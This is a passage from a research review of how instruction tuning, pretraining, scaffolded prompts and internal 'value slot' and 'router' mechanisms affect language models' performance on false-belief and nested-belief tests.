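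Average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 percent, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.03). The best models did not improve, and the highest score still came from a prompt written as an unfinished sentence. The original format had evidently lowered some tuned models' scores by a few points, but no model matched people even after the format changed.

This result covers only the wording of the request. The researchers supplied the start of the reply, so the models could not explain their reasoning before answering, as tuned models often do in ordinary use. The base models did not take the test in question form, so the result cannot show how much tuning helps when every model has to answer a question.

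### Gains on false beliefs and losses on true ones

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same 192 passages. Each had a base version and at least one tuned version, and a few also had a version trained to reason before answering. The researchers analysed individual answers instead of one average per model and gave each generation of a family its own baseline, which makes the analysis closer to a comparison of matched pairs.

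They found that instruction tuning increased the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.33, the benefit mentioned earlier. The models trained to reason gained more, at 0.74, though with a wide credible interval (0.10 to 1.39). The intervals for both estimates are probably too narrow, because the analysis doesn't account for all the passages being variations on twelve scenarios.

Larger models did better when the character's belief was false and worse when it was true, so averages hide both effects. Ending the passage with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" helped models on false-belief passages and hurt them on true-belief ones, while "Ed goes to get the keys from the" had the reverse effect. People have the same bias, and in the 41-model study its size in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. What the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the models.

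Tuning reduced the bias somewhat by improving answers to false-belief passages that ended with "goes to get". Training to reason lowered accuracy on those passages and on true beliefs. o3-mini had a similar loss on true beliefs when it reasoned more about the reworded ToMi stories.

The two studies may not conflict. If tuning raises accuracy on some kinds of passage and lowers it on others, a regression on overall accuracy can easily miss both effects. The studies also used mostly different models, with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 in one and Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 in the other.

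To check that the verb itself influences the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the activations inside the tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes for every token. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "goes to get" passages from those at the end of the matching "thinks" passages, then added the difference to the activations for a scenario they had not used to compute it.

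Adding it to "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered accuracy on true ones. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages with true beliefs raised accuracy. The model therefore represents something about the verb that pushes its answers towards a mistaken belief, regardless of what the character has seen.

### What pretraining had already produced

The developers of OLMo 2 published its training data and many intermediate versions of the model, or checkpoints, so researchers could see which patterns were present before instruction tuning. The table gives the accuracy Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured at the last pretraining checkpoint, on 48 passages of each kind. The bottom row is the mean of the four rows above it.

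| Passage | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| All passages | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

After "thinks", the model with 13 billion parameters named the start location in 94 percent of the false-belief passages, where it was the correct answer, and in 81 percent of the true-belief passages, where it was wrong. Most of the model's success on false beliefs after "thinks" therefore came from a general tendency to treat characters as mistaken. After "goes to get", it named the start location in 54 percent of false-belief passages and 10 percent of true-belief ones, so its answers did depend on what the character had seen. Both this sensitivity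 and the tendency to treat characters as mistaken arose in pretraining.

The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters passed 80 percent on a standard grammar test within 25 billion training tokens, but needed at least 300 billion before its false-belief results settled above chance. Rivière, Jones and Trott compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, whose models were trained on only 299 billion tokens and stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite training on about 4 trillion tokens. In these two families, a model needed both sufficient size and a lot of text to perform above chance.

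Rivière, Jones and Trott found that late in the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining, accuracy fell sharply on true beliefs after "thinks", just as it rose sharply on false beliefs after "goes to get". They spaced their checkpoints logarithmically, leaving wide gaps near the end, so a change that took hundreds of billions of tokens may appear abrupt. Even so, false-belief scores can change substantially without any instruction tuning.

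The answers also reflected an incomplete understanding of the story. When the researchers asked about the character who had moved the object, the 13-billion-parameter model often chose the start location after "thinks", although that character always knew where the object was. Text-davinci-003 made the same kind of error when Ullman asked about Mark. The 13-billion-parameter model could report where the object had been at the beginning and end of the story and who had moved it, but not who had put it in its first location.

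OLMo 2's base models were already trained on some instruction data, because the last phase of their pretraining included FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues saw no clear change in false-belief performance during that phase. But they report an average of 64 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model just before it began, while Trott and colleagues report 74.5 percent for the base model. The instruction data may not explain the difference, because the two groups also computed word probabilities slightly differently.

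The stories themselves were probably not in the training data. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the tuning data for the exact text of the passages and found no match. The pretraining data included web pages from the stories' online archive, but those pages did not contain the passages. The models could still have learned the general Sally–Anne plot from other sources.

### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

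Researchers can also examine OLMo 2's tuning stages separately, because its developers released a version after each one: supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the first two stages produced most of the improvement on false-belief passages, mainly in the smaller models. On true-belief passages, tuning usually made no difference, but it clearly lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score. That model may have learned the usual plot so well in pretraining that further training strengthened its tendency to follow it.

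OLMo 2's tuning stages do not reproduce FeedME or RLHF with PPO. Unlike PPO, direct preference optimization needs no separate reward model and does not have the model generate new responses during training. OLMo 2 therefore has no exact counterpart to the gain from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003.

Two other studies compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning by training models directly on theory-of-mind stories. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, was 86.5 percent after supervised tuning and 84.5 percent after reinforcement learning. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) also reports no advantage for reinforcement learning on first-order questions, but it reports a 10.3 percent advantage on second-order questions, which are about what one character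 thinks another believes.

In the 2025 study, even a model with only half a billion parameters answered 88 percent of fourth-order questions correctly after supervised tuning on false-belief stories. Supervised tuning also reduced the models' scores on a set of mathematics problems almost to zero, while reinforcement learning did not. These results are relevant to Pang and colleagues' suggestion that developers may have deliberately trained models on false-belief tasks. They are weak evidence about general instruction tuning, where such stories would be at most a tiny part of the data.

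### Nested beliefs and the scaffold

The largest reported effect of tuning is on questions about second-order beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* used very short texts. In one, Ben believes that a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is red, and the model has to say what colour Anna thinks Ben believes the cup is, which is blue. Both colours appear in the text and the order of the statements varies, so a model that picks one at random scores 50 percent.

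Base versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 32 billion parameters failed this test, usually by naming the true colour. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions improved little with solved examples but succeeded with a scaffold, a prompt that sets out the steps of the reasoning. The full scaffold spelled out the nested beliefs. A minimal one gave only two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, without a rule for choosing the answer.

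| Version of Qwen2.5 and prompt | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base, unfinished sentence only | 9% | fails |
| Base, solved examples | 11% | 37% |
| Base, minimal scaffold | 99% | 100% |
| Base, full scaffold | 100% | 100% |
| Tuned, no scaffold | 94% | not reported |

The scaffold and the tuning had almost the same effect on the 7-billion-parameter model. The base version must therefore already have been able to produce the right answer. The researchers call its failure one of elicitation, meaning that the ordinary prompt did not get the model to use this ability.

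The scaffold results show that the base model can find and report Ben's belief when a conflicting fact is present, but they are weaker evidence that it can reason about Anna's view of that belief. The correct answer is always the colour in Ben's belief, so a model could ignore Anna and still get every item right. A scaffold that starts by directing the model to Ben's belief therefore gives it most of what it needs to answer.

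The comparison between 9 and 94 percent also seems to mix two prompt formats. The base model continued an unfinished sentence, while the tuned model apparently answered in a chat. The tuned model's second-order answers were close to perfect only in the chat format, and were near chance when it was given plain unfinished sentences. So the 85-point difference combines the effect of tuning with the effect of a format that only the tuned model had learned to use. The near-chance result still suggests that tuning weakened the base model's strong tendency to name the true colour.

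The researchers checked the result with another nested task, a story in which someone moves an object while a character is away. The tuned Qwen model scored 97 percent. A tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 88 percent on the colour test but 57 to 65 percent on this one, because it relied on the order in which the story mentioned the two locations.

### A value slot and a router

The same paper proposes how models keep beliefs and facts separate. Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It has to store both colours and select the right one for the question. According to the paper, the model does this with two separate parts of its activations. A "value slot" holds a colour, and a "router" at the end of the question determines whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality.

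The evidence comes from exchanging small parts of the activations between runs:

1. The model reads a text in which the relevant colour is blue, and another in which it is red.
2. A search procedure looks for a small component of the activations that controls the answer.
3. The researchers copy this component from the "red" run into the "blue" run and leave everything else unchanged.
4. If the answer changes from blue to red, the component controls the colour.

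A component found in this way with questions about beliefs kept 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect on questions about reality, so the value slot does not mark a colour as believed or true. When the researchers copied the router from a text about another object in a third colour, the answer switched between the believed and the true colour of the original object, and the third colour never appeared. Removing the router from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero.

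The researchers also tested beliefs the text does not state. If Anna sees Ben paint a cup blue but does not see someone else paint it red, the model has to infer what colour she thinks it is. Changing which painter she saw changed the model's answer in about 99 percent of cases, and the model stored the inferred colour in the same value slot as a stated one. This inference is the part closest to a false-belief task, but the researchers have not found which of the model's components do it.

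For first-order questions, tuning seems to reuse what the model learned in pretraining. Four solved examples raised the 7-billion-parameter base model to 95 percent on questions where a belief conflicts with reality, and the tuned model's value slot matched the base model's as closely as the method could measure. Tuning may also have changed how a model infers a belief from what a character sees. In the tuned Qwen model, the component that controlled stated beliefs influenced inferred beliefs less than it did in the base models, but the tuned OLMo 2 model did not show this change.

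In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that the router is not specific to beliefs. In base models with about 3 billion parameters, a component that controlled answers about one kind of context also controlled answers about others, including paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. The mechanism looks like a general way of keeping different versions of the same facts separate, which theory of mind requires but is not itself theory of mind.

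One of the models with this router was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Other Pythia models, smaller and larger, performed at chance on the 192 passages. A model can therefore keep a stated belief separate from the facts and still be unable to infer a character's belief from a story.

The account has been tested only on short, artificial texts with one-word answers, mostly colours. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five sets of items, although the value-slot result was stable across all five. The 14-billion-parameter models gave more consistent results.

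### Having an ability and displaying it

A model can score low because it cannot work out the answer, or because it can but does not do so with that prompt. Other prompts can help distinguish the two cases if they do not supply the answer or a shortcut to it. Experiments in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* show both cases in one model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

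With four solved examples, this model was right in 87 percent of cases where it had to infer a character's belief from what she had seen, whatever the order of events. It evidently had this ability but did not use it reliably without the examples. When a stated belief conflicted with a stated fact, the examples instead taught the model to choose by the order of the sentences. Someone who scored the answers without checking for the effect of order could have mistaken this for a hidden ability.

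The distinction explains part of the conflict over tuning. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of two words at the end of an unfinished sentence, so a base model had to do little more than follow the story. Tuning could therefore help little by teaching the model how to respond. On the nested questions, base models strongly preferred the true colour, and either tuning or a scaffold could overcome that preference. Tuning may therefore have had a larger effect on nested beliefs because models needed more prompting there, rather than because it gave them a new ability to reason about minds.

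Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compared word probabilities, and still found that tuning improved answers to false-belief passages ending with "goes to get". A change in what the model displays therefore cannot explain all of tuning's effect. Tuning might have strengthened the inference itself, or only weakened a preference for the object's real location. Giving matched base and tuned models the same scaffold on both false- and true-belief passages would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the base model caught up on both kinds of passage, tuning would mainly have changed what the model displayed.

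### What carries over to GPT-3

Instruction tuning is not necessary for a score like text-davinci-002's. The base OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 74.5 percent, about the same as text-davinci-002 on these passages when the researchers compared word probabilities. This result makes it plausible that code-davinci-002 could have scored similarly, but it is not evidence that it did.

Pretraining alone could also have produced a jump like the one in Kosinski's first results. Each of his early tasks had two direct and two indirect false-belief prompts. If the base OLMo 2 models were as accurate on those prompts as in the table above, and their errors were independent, the 7-billion-parameter model would solve almost none of his tasks, the 13-billion model about 26 percent, and the 32-billion model about 67 percent.

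Kosinski's final battery had two false-belief and six true-belief prompts per task, all indirect. For this battery, the same calculation gives almost zero for the first model, 15 percent for the second and 12 percent for the third. The steep rise disappears, much as text-davinci-002's lead over text-davinci-001 did. The calculation assumes that the models always get the facts right and that Kosinski's stories are as hard as the 192 passages.

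Tuning could still have contributed much of the 13-point difference between davinci and text-davinci-002. When the models had to produce the missing word themselves, davinci scored 60.4 percent and text-davinci-002 scored 73.4 percent. If code-davinci-002 would also have scored 60.4 percent, and FeedME had the average effect that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found for tuning, text-davinci-002 would have scored about 68 percent, a little over half of the gain. Using the ends of their credible interval, the prediction ranges from 62 to 73 percent. The results from the open models are therefore compatible with tuning having caused almost none of the gain or nearly all of it.

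Davinci had more than ten times as many parameters as the best OLMo 2 model, but GPT-3's training text, estimated at just over 200 billion words, was closer in size to Pythia's than to OLMo 2's trillions of tokens. In the 41-model study, scores rose 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, GPT-3 would have gained about 22 points from ada to davinci, roughly twice its actual gain. A shortage of training text could explain the difference. If so, more text could have helped code-davinci-002 even without more parameters. OpenAI did not disclose how much text it used for that model. It did disclose that it added large amounts of source code, but none of the three studies varied the share of code in pretraining.
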